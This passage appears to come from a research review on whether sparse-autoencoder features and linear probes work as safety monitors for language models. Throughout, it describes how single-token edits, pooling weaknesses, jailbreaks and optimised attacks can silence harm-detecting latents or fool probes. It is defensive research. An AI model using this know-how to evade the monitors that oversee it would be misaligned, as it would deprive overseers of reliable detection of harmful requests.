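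The attack consistently failed to switch on the latents that had the lowest values on the original text. Li and colleagues think that most of these were dead latents, which no text activates. Alternatively, if these latents had the most negative pre-activations, they were also the furthest below their thresholds, and a one-token change may have been too small to activate them. The attack usually worked in the targeted version of the task, where every chosen latent was active on the second text and so couldn't be dead. The failure is mildly good news for monitoring, because it means that an attacker who changes only one token can't set off any alarm they choose from any starting text.

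Attacks also worked at other depths of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. Targeted attacks on the whole set became less effective in deeper layers, while untargeted ones became more effective. Li and colleagues attribute the trend to differences between the model's layers, not to the SAEs. Whatever the cause, moving a monitor to another layer makes it harder to imitate a chosen text or harder to disguise the original, but not both.

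They also gave texts edited to attack one model to another model. The edits still moved the latents towards the target and away from the original, but less than in the first model. (They call the loss "notable" in one place and "marginal" in another.) They tested this only for whole sets of latents, because latent 500 of one SAE does not correspond to latent 500 of another. We therefore don't know whether an attacker without access to the monitored model could silence a chosen latent in it. The untargeted results should also be compared with a baseline well below 100% overlap, since even a harmless change of wording removes a good part of the active set.

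### What ordinary rewording does

To see how much a harmless change removes, Li and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write 50 versions of a text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. They did not search for a damaging word, and they averaged the results over all 50 versions.

| Model and SAE | Overlap with the original (%) | Selected latents switched on (%) | Selected latents switched off (%) |
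|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 latents | 73.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 latents | 70.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 71.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 68.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | 66.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Substituting one synonym removed between a quarter and a third of the most active latents but flipped none of the selected ones. We can learn little from the column for switching latents on, because the search couldn't activate those lowest-valued latents either. The last column matters most because the latents selected for it were the most active on each text. The search silenced them in most attempts, while synonyms silenced none of them.

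This is bad for monitors that read the whole set. Such a monitor might store the active latents of known harmful requests and flag any text that shares at least 60% of them with a stored request. A copy of a stored request with one synonym swapped in would still be above that threshold on average, at 66–73%. If a second synonym removed the same share again, the overlap would fall to about 44–54%, and the monitor would miss the copy. Lowering the threshold to 40% would catch it but would also let an attacker cause false alarms, because the targeted attack brought unrelated texts to within about 15 percentage points of the overlap that one synonym leaves, or somewhere around 55%. So no threshold would both tolerate ordinary rewording and exclude unrelated texts edited to resemble a stored request.

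For an alarm on one strong latent, the result is more encouraging about honest users but no more encouraging about attackers. Reliability on ordinary rewordings is a poor guide to such an alarm's reliability under attack. Someone might deploy the alarm because it never missed in tests with synonyms, and an attacker with access to the model could then silence it with one well-chosen token.

The row of zeros probably overstates how stable the latents are, even under ordinary rewording. Li and colleagues chose the latents for this control by their strength, and they note that this method may include some that are almost always active. A latent that is active on nearly every text will stay active when a word is replaced with a synonym, but it would be useless as an alarm.

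*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) supports this suspicion. Huang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. Common latents, active at least half the time, stayed active in 96% to nearly 100% of cases. Rare latents, active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, stayed active in 65% of cases in a small SAE and 58.5% in a larger one. A latent for bioweapons or deception would presumably be rare, and might well be rarer than any in these figures, since Huang and colleagues excluded latents active less than 0.5% of the time because they had too few examples of them.

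A latent's distance from the TopK cutoff explains much of the contrast with the synonym control. Huang and colleagues measured how far each active latent's score was above the cutoff. Under paraphrase, 94.1% of the latents closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. This distance predicted which latents would drop out with an AUROC of 0.728 at the main layer and between 0.747 and 0.850 at six other depths. Li and colleagues had tested the strongest latents on each text, which are the ones that should survive. A monitor, however, has to use the same latent on every text, including texts where that latent is only just active.

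Huang and colleagues also trained SAEs in three widths with three values of k, the number of latents an SAE may keep, to separate the effects of width and k. Raising k from 32 to 128 cut the survival rate of rare latents from 64.5% to 49.7%, while quadrupling the width barely affected it. The larger k also gave better reconstructions, so a developer who chose among these SAEs by reconstruction error would have picked those with the least reliable rare latents.

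Both Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues changed the wording and tried to keep the meaning, whereas *Beyond a Bag of Features* added to the meaning. The researchers put between one and five compatible adjectives before each of 200 nouns, turning "shovel" into "yellow shovel", for example. They read the latents at the noun itself, so the result doesn't depend on an added summary prompt. The adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the bare noun, even though the noun still applied, and more adjectives switched off more latents.

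*Beyond a Bag of Features* reports broadly similar trends in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and in several types of SAE. Running the same SAE on the activations of earlier layers showed that roughly 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active at an earlier layer. A monitor could do this too, and might recover some of what it misses at any one layer. At the noun, about 80% of the lost latents had pre-activations near zero and few had strongly negative ones, so the adjective had mostly removed the evidence for the latent and only occasionally produced evidence against it.

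### From changed features to a failed monitor

Li and colleagues didn't run a monitor, so they didn't set a cutoff on harmful texts or count misses on those texts and false alarms on harmless ones. Applying their results to monitors requires assuming that the monitor reads the latents where they did, that the edited texts still deserved a flag, and that the monitor relied on the latents that changed.

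The reading position matters because a real monitor would probably not look only at the last token of an added prompt. At that token the model is about to say what the text was about, and the monitor has only one activation of the latent to use. Li and colleagues also ran a smaller test without the added prompt. They chose some latents with clear descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, took the texts that activated each one most strongly, and read the latent at the tokens where it was normally active. For the two latents whose results they print, changing one earlier token silenced the latent at each of three positions, even though the token at the reading position stayed the same.

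The test is demanding because it used the latents' strongest texts, where one would expect wide margins. But the researchers used a different edit for each position, and none of the printed edits turns the latent off on every token of a text. Evading an alarm on the latent's maximum activation would require that, and it might take several edits, or so many that the request stops making sense. None of these studies measured how many edits it takes.

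The second assumption does not hold for every edit, because some changed the meaning. In one printed example, the new token replaced the noun that gave a business headline its subject. If a latent for that subject switches off after such an edit, it is working properly. Other examples keep all the original words. In one, the researchers added a single unrelated token after a request for a threatening letter, and the overlap with the original fell to about 20%. Li and colleagues also found that linear probes on the model's activations failed to identify the text's broad category hardly more often than before. This is reasonable evidence that harmful requests remained recognisably harmful, but weaker evidence about single latents. These are often much more specific than "harmful", and an edit can make a request's exact subject unclear while leaving the request harmful.

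The overlap ratio ignores how strongly each latent is active, so it doesn't show whether an edit changed the latents that matter to a monitor. Suppose a text has ten active latents, one with a value of 8 and nine with values around 0.5. An edit that swaps seven of the weak latents for others lowers the overlap to 0.3, but an alarm on the strong latent still reads 8. If an edit instead replaces only the strong latent, the overlap is 0.9 and the alarm does not go off. The results for single latents are therefore much better evidence against a single-feature alarm than the more striking results for the whole set.

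An SAE probe lies between these cases, since it reads many latents but gives them unequal weights. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* tests how changes in the latents affect such a probe. The researchers used 1,200 prompts to train one probe on Gemma 3 4B and one on Llama 3.1 8B to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then froze the probes and altered 300 test prompts by adding context, changing the format or making small local edits, without searching for damaging changes.

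Because a probe's score is a weighted sum, the effect of an alteration splits exactly into one term for each latent:

change in score = Σ w_i Δz_i

where w_i is the probe's weight on latent i and Δz_i is the change in that latent's value, rescaled as it was for training. The terms can cancel. If a prompt is 3.0 above the cutoff and three latents contribute −1.2, +0.9 and −0.5, the score falls by 0.8 and the verdict stands.

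The latents that moved most consistently also contributed a lot to the probes' scores. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* compares them with other latents with weights of the same size and finds that they contributed, on average, about 11 times as much to the score on Gemma and 17 times as much on Llama. They also contributed about twice as much as the latents with the largest weights. Someone who inspected only the weights to see what the probe relies on would have missed many of the latents through which rewording affects it.

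Some prompts that the probes had classified correctly became repeat failures, defined as a wrong verdict on at least two of ten altered versions. A prompt's distance from the cutoff before any alteration predicted these failures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.863 for Gemma and 0.901 for Llama. Adding the contributions of the consistently moving latents raised the AUROC to 0.935 and 0.958. So for these probes, changed features can lead to a wrong verdict, but this depends on how far the prompt was from the cutoff to begin with. These AUROCs don't measure how common the failures were, and a search for damaging edits would presumably produce more of them.

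None of these 2026 studies repeats Li and colleagues' token search on other SAEs, so the 90% figure for switching latents off comes from one group's work with three models. The closest image experiment, in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), tested whether an attack on an image classifier itself still works after the activations pass through an SAE. The researchers replaced the activations at one layer of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, with the SAE's reconstruction. Depending on the layer, accuracy was 86–99% on unaltered images and 85–98% on images with random noise, but only 1–11% on attacked ones, so the latents had evidently preserved most of the change that fooled the model. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly inserts SAEs into running language models to test whether they hinder attacks.

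In the image experiment, the latents changed along with the model's answer, so a monitor reading them could have detected the change. Li and colleagues' edits are more troubling for monitoring because they changed the latents while the model's interpretation of the text seems to have stayed much the same.

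## Whether the same changes fool linear probes

The best evidence that these edits didn't change the model's interpretation comes from linear probes. For each model and dataset, Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict the text's broad category from the model's activations: whether a prompt was harmful, a headline was about business, a film review was positive, or a sentence was about art and the humanities. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. For each probe, they then drew 600 of the edited texts at random and measured how much the false negative rate rose.

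| Rise in false negative rate (percentage points) | Harmful prompts | Business headlines | Positive reviews | Art and humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The largest rise was only 27 texts out of 600. For harmful prompts on Gemma 2 9B, the rise was about 5 texts, although one searched token switched off about 90% of the selected strong latents in that model. Film reviews had the largest rise in all three models, perhaps because the sentiment of a short review can depend on a single word. If so, the probe was right about some of the new misses, because the edited reviews were no longer positive.

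In this check, a linear classifier could still detect the category from the edited activations. This rules out explaining the feature results by saying that the edits garbled the activations too badly for any monitor to work.

It doesn't measure false alarms, though. The original texts in each dataset are all positive cases, so the 90% accuracy also reflects only misses, and a probe that called every text harmful would have passed. A probe trained on both categories is unlikely to be that bad, but its false alarms could have risen without affecting these numbers.

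### Edits aimed at one monitor and read by another

A more serious limit is that the search optimised every edit against the SAE. The probe never faced an attack of its own.

For example, suppose a latent has a margin of 3.0, a probe has a margin of 2.0, and their weight vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1. The smallest shift that silences the latent has length 3.0 and lowers the probe's score by only 0.3, so the probe's classification doesn't change. The smallest shift that fools the probe has length 2.0 and lowers the latent's pre-activation by only 0.2, so the latent stays active. Someone who ran only the attack on the latent would conclude that the probe was more robust, even though it takes a smaller shift to fool.

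A fair comparison would therefore optimise a separate attack against each monitor, with the same number of changed tokens and the same amount of computation. Both monitors would read the same layer and pool over tokens in the same way. They would be about equally accurate on unaltered text, since a monitor that already misses a fifth of harmful requests has fewer correct detections for an attack to remove. Their cutoffs would give the same false-alarm rate, because letting a monitor flag more harmless text can make it harder to evade.

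Linear probes can also be fragile, even under changes that no attacker designed. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B to tell malicious messages from harmless ones, then added ordinary typing errors to the test messages, about three characters' worth each. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but with the cutoff set to allow 1% false alarms, the share of malicious messages that the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

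As of October 2026, no study on arXiv seems to meet all of these conditions. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) compares linear probes with SAE probes at the same layer, with the same pooling rules and at a 1% false-alarm rate, but does not include an attacker. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* includes an attacker, but inserts the SAE into the model instead of using it as a monitor.

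*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) comes closest to testing this, but does not test it directly. It tested seven safeguards one at a time on Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, running the same kind of search against each with full knowledge of that safeguard. Two of the seven were linear probes, with cutoffs set to block 1% of a separate collection of harmless instructions. The probe at a middle layer separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93, yet it blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the search had moved their scores into the range of harmless text. Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of 100 harmful requests. Neither probe measurably lowered that rate, while a separate classifier model cut it to 3%.

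This result is very different from the small rises in Li and colleagues' table, but the two are compatible because Li and colleagues' search ignored the probe, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's had to get past it. The results don't show that a probe is as easy to fool as a latent. Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test an SAE, and their search could surround a request with whole sentences, whereas Li and colleagues' could change only one token. Some of the failure may also come from the cutoff, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 can catch rather few requests at a 1% false-alarm rate even before an attack.

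*Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) notes similar results, in which attacks and trained models optimised for evasion got past several kinds of monitor that read a model's internal state.

### One latent or many

There is no direct test, but an SAE probe should in some cases be harder to fool than a single-feature alarm, because its score is a weighted sum of many latents (1,024 in Tyagi and Heimersheim's version), while the alarm uses only one.

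Suppose a text has 100 active latents, and an edit switches off 32 of them and switches on 32 others, which is about what one synonym did in Li and colleagues' control. Suppose each of these 64 changes moves the probe's score by 0.2, up or down with equal chance. Most of the changes cancel, and the typical net effect is 0.2 × √64 = 1.6. A text that started 3.0 above the cutoff would fall below it only about 3% of the time. An alarm on one of the 100 original latents would fail 32% of the time, if each is equally likely to switch off.

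An alarm on a strong latent would do better than this, since weak latents turn off first. But once that latent is off, nothing else in the activation can set off the alarm.

The probe's margin protects it only if the changes to its score mostly cancel out. An attacker optimising against the probe would search for edits whose changes push the score the same way. In the example, 16 downward changes are enough to fool the probe if the other 48 cancel out, and if all 64 were downward, the score would fall by 12.8.

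How well a probe tolerates the loss of a latent also depends on how evenly it spreads its weights. If a single latent supplies 3.5 of the score, the probe fails when that latent fails. Tyagi and Heimersheim fitted their SAE probes with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero, because they hypothesized that only a few latents are relevant to a given concept. This makes a probe easier to inspect but leaves fewer latents to compensate when one fails. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* also found that some latents move consistently under rewording, so real changes are less scattered than in the example.

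An ordinary linear probe can be written in terms of latents as well. Let z_i be latent i's value and d_i its column of W_dec. Then

w·h = w·b_dec + Σ z_i (w·d_i) + w·(h − ĥ).

The last term is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It matters most when a latent is close to its threshold. If a tiny shift drops a JumpReLU latent from its threshold value to zero, its term in the sum vanishes, but the reconstruction error changes by an equal and opposite amount. The linear probe's score therefore moves only by w·δ, however many latents switch. An SAE probe has no error term to offset the jump.

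*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives some evidence that the unreconstructed part can matter a good deal. The experiment removed the contributions of 50 SAE latents chosen to reproduce the score of a linear probe for whether a statement is true. This flipped 32.7% of the probe's classifications when it was applied to the SAE's reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it was applied to the original activation. Removing 100 latents raised the second figure to 4.5%. The experiment altered activations directly rather than editing text, so it doesn't show how an attacker's wording would affect the probe. But the result is consistent with Li and colleagues' check, in which the latents changed and the probes' outputs hardly did.

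### Pooling over tokens

Pooling can matter as much as the choice between latents and raw activations. An alarm based on a latent's maximum across tokens is easy to trigger but harder to suppress, because the latent has to stay off on every token.

Suppose an edit has a 90% chance of silencing the latent at any given token. If the latent was active on 6 tokens and the outcomes are independent, the edit silences it on all 6, and so silences the alarm, 53% of the time. With 20 tokens, that falls to 12%. In practice the outcomes aren't independent, because one early edit can shift all the later activations in the same direction, so the real protection is probably weaker. But a latent that is active throughout a harmful request should still be harder to silence than Li and colleagues' figure for a single reading position suggests.

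The drawback is false alarms. If a latent has a one in a thousand chance of activating by accident on each harmless token, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens sets off the alarm 63% of the time. An attacker may also want false alarms, since an operator who sees too many will raise the cutoff or stop checking the alarms.

Taking the maximum protects an SAE probe less than it protects an alarm. If the probe takes each latent's maximum before adding up the weighted results, an added token can lower the score by activating a latent with a negative weight, which is one that indicated harmless text in training. Suppose a weapons latent peaks at 4 with a weight of 1, and a fiction latent has a weight of −1. One token anywhere in the text that activates the fiction latent at 3 lowers the score from 4 to 1, although the weapons latent is as active as before. Computing a score at each token and then taking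 the highest score avoids this.

Averaging has the opposite weakness, because harmless text dilutes a harmful passage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of both effects on real data, using linear probes trained on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Two of the monitors were trained the same way but combined the scores at each token differently. One took the mean, and the other took the highest value of a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

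| | Mean score (%) | Highest running average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short requests | 13.7 | 11.4 |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1 | 1.7 |
| Short requests with known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 3.0 |
| Short requests rewritten as part of a story | 47.6 | 14.2 |
| **False alarms** | | |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5 | 13.6 |
| Harmless conversations about security | 8.2 | 75.4 |

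A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that a model complies when it would otherwise refuse. The mean missed nearly every request buried in a long prompt. The highest running average caught nearly all of them, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. More elaborate probes did much better, though the researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They did not test SAE latents.

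David and colleagues' results on typing errors show that the best pooling rule depends on where in the message the errors are. Their weak probe read only the last token, and the errors were mostly near the end. A typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. A 50-degree rotation shifts an activation by about 85% of its length, but the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

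Probes that pooled over the whole message therefore lost at most half a point of detection, while the last-token probe lost 12 points. When the researchers put a typo in every second word, the last-token probe lost 6.9 points, and probes that selected the most informative tokens lost about 3.9. A small neural network whose outputs were averaged over all tokens lost 16.8 points, because half the words in the average contained errors.

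They also found that adding about 30 tokens of fixed text after the message and reading the last-token probe at the end of that text cut the loss from 12 points to 0.6. Li and colleagues' summary prompt is a shorter addition of the same kind, so a probe read at its end would have had some of this protection. Li and colleagues read their latents at that position, but the latents still switched off when they used the search to choose the token.

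### Linear probes under human attack

Automated attacks with full access to a model are a harsher test than most deployed monitors will face. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports how a linear probe performed against human attackers. The paper describes the safeguards Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

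They trained a probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 at once and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges that red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) had written to extract such information, none of which had been used in training. With the cutoff set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. That was better than a small separate classifier model and almost as good as a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the probe used a tiny fraction of the compute. But it raised more false alarms than the classifiers did on harmless scientific requests.

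Pooling was important here too. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that a single very high score couldn't get a whole exchange flagged. They also gave more weight to the tokens where the probe most strongly indicated harm. Leaving out either step let more attacks through, and leaving out both let the most through.

These 7,000 exchanges were a fixed collection, so, as in Li and colleagues' check, nobody had written the attacks against the probe being tested. A better test is the red-teaming of the finished system that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that system, a probe screened every exchange and passed suspicious ones (about 5.5% of ordinary traffic) to a second stage, which combined the probe's score with a classifier's. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, meaning an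 attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight.

An exchange that the probe scored below its cutoff never reached the classifier, so fooling the probe would have been enough to beat the system. The red-teamers' failure to do this reliably is evidence that a well-trained probe can hold up against determined people. It is weaker evidence about a probe used alone, because the classifier checked what the probe flagged, so the probe could use a low cutoff that would have caused far too many refusals by itself. The red-teamers also had to get useful answers out of the model, which is harder than just lowering the probe's score. The experiment didn't test SAE latents, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better or worse.

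### Whether jailbreaks remove the signal of harm

A probe can withstand jailbreaks only if the model still represents the request as harmful while complying with it. Several studies from 2026 report that it often does, but the strength of their evidence varies.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines jailbreaks in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. A probe for harm had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on every model in the main comparison, and the same models complied with at least 95 of 100 harmful requests. A model can therefore represent harm and still comply, but the result doesn't show that the signal withstands an attack. The probe read the last token of the prompt, which comes before any of the attacker's text, so the activation there is identical with and without the jailbreak.

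Yin, Han and Li (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* because their jailbreaks changed the prompt itself. They collected 176 prompt pairs for Llama 3 8B and 378 for Llama 2 7B in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the jailbroken one. In the middle layers, average activity along the direction associated with refusing harmful requests fell by 28% in Llama 3 and 44% in Llama 2, so the jailbreaks weakened the signal without removing it.

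Yin and colleagues traced this to different attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. The jailbreaks suppressed about 20 heads in each model, mostly in the earliest layers, while a similar number, mostly in the middle layers, responded more strongly. A monitor at a middle layer might therefore catch jailbreaks that one at an early layer misses.

They also built a detector that reads such signals without training. Its average F1 score across ten collections of harmful and harmless prompts was 0.888 on Llama 3 8B but only 0.752 on Llama 2 7B. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. WildGuard, a classifier model trained for the purpose, scored 0.880. All of these attacks were meant to fool the model, and none was optimised against the detector. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe also read a middle layer, and its signal was lost when the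 search for attacks had to evade the probe.

Some jailbreaks suppress the model's internal harmfulness signal even though they weren't designed to fool a monitor. *HARC* (2026) compares three jailbreaks and finds that a role-playing prompt left the signal intact, while requests rewritten by another language model or disguised as programming tasks suppressed it. Once the model began to answer, the signal was strong for the role-playing and rewritten requests but only partly recovered for the programming ones. A monitor that also checks the response would therefore catch some jailbreaks it would miss from the prompt alone, but only after the model has started to answer.

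## Detecting harmful requests on unfamiliar data

Some of those jailbreaks hid the signal of harm even though nobody had designed them to evade a monitor. A monitor can also fail without any attack, because its training examples contain accidental cues. If every harmful example is a command and many of the harmless ones are questions, a probe can score well by treating a question mark as a sign of harmlessness. It will then pass a harmful question, whether or not the user phrased it that way to evade the probe.

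Bricken and colleagues attacked their bioweapons classifiers using one such cue, the academic formatting that marked harmless prompts in their synthetic training data. They took 300 harmful prompts and added harmless text that activated the formatting latent. The SAE probe then classified almost all of the altered prompts as strongly harmless. The linear probe, which had learned the same cue without using latents, also classified them as harmless. Text chosen by inspecting the linear probe's largest weights had much less effect on either classifier. The SAE made the shared weakness easier to find, which helps a developer but also any attacker with access to the SAE.

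Tests on unfamiliar data can expose weaknesses that an attacker could use, but they can't show that a monitor has none. If a monitor catches 990 of 1,000 unfamiliar harmful requests, its false negative rate is only 1%, but an attacker who can keep trying variations needs just one request like the ten it missed. Two monitors may also rank differently under attack than they do on unfamiliar data. One could be more accurate than the other in a new language but easier to evade with an edit found by search.

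### The hopeful case and a wider test

The idea that SAE probes might hold up better than linear probes on new data comes largely from the bioweapons note. Bricken and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier on synthetic prompts about biology and tested them on several other collections. One contained synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64. The SAE probe's AUROC on this set was 0.96 and the linear probe's was 0.90, a wider gap than on the original prompts. In one of their examples, the linear probe classified a question about recovering from pneumonia differently when it was written in text-message spelling, while the SAE probe classified both versions as harmless.

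We would expect this if some latents represent a concept such as "dangerous pathogen" however a text expresses it. But the linear probe did slightly better on a test set labelled "human", as opposed to the synthetic ones. The SAE in the translation test was also unusual, because biology text made up 90% of its training mix. Bricken and colleagues presented all these results as preliminary and suggested that raw activations may be preferable when performance matters more than being able to interpret the classifier.

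To test whether SAE probes are better across a wide range of topics, Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a message is spam, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a post is hateful and whether a historical figure was a politician. Most of the tasks have nothing to do with safety. Working mainly with Gemma 2 9B, they compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and small neural networks.

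With several SAEs and settings to choose from, it's easy to find one that beats the linear probe on the test data by luck. To avoid this, the researchers chose the method for each task that did best on separate validation data, as a developer would have to, and then recorded its test score. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

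They expected SAE probes to be more useful under difficult conditions, so in separate tests they cut the training set to as few as 2 examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and randomly flipped up to half of the training labels. Flipped labels make validation scores unreliable, so in that condition they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement on average at any level of difficulty, and they found no improvement when they repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 8B. This counts against the argument that a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents will overfit less, because overfitting is worst when labels are scarce or wrong.

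For eight of the tasks, they also tested on 300 examples that differed in kind from the training data, such as translated prompts or altered names. They again compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which usually did better.

One of the failures came from a single latent. The task was to tell whether a sentence mentions a living room, and the best latent, whose description was about living rooms and parlours, had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones. The latent was more active on the English phrase "living room" than on its translation into any of 15 languages, and it wasn't active at all on the French phrase. It detects the English phrase, though its description makes it look more general. No choice of weights could make it useful on French text, and an alarm based on it would have missed the French phrase.

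### Harmful intent with unseen jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a task much closer to what a safety monitor would have to do. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, even if a jailbreak had made the model comply.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Smith and colleagues added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts in training and kept two others for the test. They also made prompts that contain harmful wording but ask for nothing harmful. In training, some of these asked the model only to count the words in a harmful request. In the test, they asked it to repeat the request in capital letters or list synonyms for some of its words. The test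 prompts also came from different collections, including AdvBench, an internal set of chats, and prompts that sound toxic but aren't. The training set had 4,046 examples, and the shifted test set had 3,850.

This is a good design because a probe can succeed only by detecting what the user wants, not by reacting to alarming words or signs of a jailbreak.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted set. Single latents were much worse and mostly couldn't fit even the training set. Probes that combined about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on the shifted set. Smith and colleagues had instead predicted that a probe limited to a few latents would lose some accuracy on familiar data but keep more of it on new data.

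Part of the problem was that the SAE discarded useful information. On familiar test data, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ had an AUROC only 0.0018 lower than one trained on the real activation h. On the shifted set, the gap was 0.048, about 27 times as large. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have concluded that the SAE kept everything a monitor needs.

The comparison slightly favoured the linear probe in one respect. While preparing the data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and similar formatting differences before training either kind of probe. Without the SAE, they might not have noticed the difference, and the linear probe would probably have learned to rely on it.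 Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a collection of human and AI-written text, where the AI-written examples were more likely to end in a full stop. They also found this flaw without an SAE, by running a linear probe over a large body of ordinary text and looking at the tokens that scored highest.

After this project, the team stopped prioritising basic research on SAEs. They said the probing result was disheartening but wouldn't have been enough by itself to justify the decision. Other groups had reported disappointing results from using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and the list of known flaws, such as missing features, was growing. The team still expected SAEs to be helpful for exploring behaviour that nobody understands yet.

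One result from outside safety is more favorable to single features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested how well features that indicate whether a question can be answered ("answerability") transfer from one dataset to another. Linear probes did better than these features on the kind of data the probes were trained on. On other datasets both methods were erratic, and some single features transferred as well as the probes. That is encouraging for a developer who already knows which feature to pick, but identifying that feature would require examples of the new data.

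### Pooling and the strength of the baseline

The strongest results in favour of SAE probes come from OpenAI's *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), which used activations from GPT-4o and an SAE with 512,000 latents. The probes were tested on detecting harassment and violence in 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand. They were also tested on detecting wrong answers to obscure factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. The SAE probe used the maximum activation of each of 1,000 latents over the whole passage, with the latents chosen the same way as in Kantamneni and colleagues' work, while the linear probe used only the last token.

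On familiar data, the SAE probe generally did better. The exception was film reviews with few labelled examples, apparently because of the pooling. Reading the latents at the last token worked better there, perhaps because the model has gathered the review's sentiment by that point and the other tokens mostly add noise.

The advantage was less reliable on shifted data. Tillman and Mossing tested harassment and violence detection under two shifts, one from English to other languages and one between single messages and longer conversations. In two of these four cases, the SAE probe did worse on the shifted data than a linear probe that matched it on familiar data. The language shift was harder for the SAE probe, while the two methods performed more similarly on the conversation shift.

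This comparison measures how much of its performance a probe keeps after the shift. It doesn't directly show which probe a developer with a fixed number of labels should use, because the SAE probe started from a higher level. Each category also had only 522 test passages before Tillman and Mossing split them by language or format, so a modest difference in AUROC could be due to chance.

Pooling explains much of the difference between these results and the negative ones. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly read the last token, where their SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the tasks compared. When they gave the SAE probe each latent's maximum over all tokens, as Bricken and colleagues and Tillman and Mossing did, it won on 19.6%.

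But this gave the SAE probe information from the whole text, while the linear probe still used only one token. Bricken and colleagues had tried to make the comparison fairer by also taking the maximum of each entry of the activation across tokens. This doesn't work well, because a single entry of an activation has no particular meaning. Suppose activations have two entries and the probe's weights are 1 and −1. A token with the activation (3, 0) scores 3, which is strong evidence of harm. If another token has the activation (0, 3), the maximum of each entry gives (3, 3), which matches neither token and scores 0, so the evidence is lost. Tillman and Mossing likewise found that taking the maximum of each entry made their linear probe worse.

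Kantamneni and colleagues built a fairer baseline that learns which tokens to read. It computes

score = Σ_t α_t (v·h_t), where α_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s).

Here h_t is the activation at token t, and the weights α_t add up to 1 over the text. The learned vector v determines what counts as evidence, as in an ordinary linear probe, and the learned vector q determines how much each token counts. The SAE probes' share of wins fell from 19.6% to 8.7% when this probe was added to the ordinary methods and both sides could choose between pooled and last-token versions.

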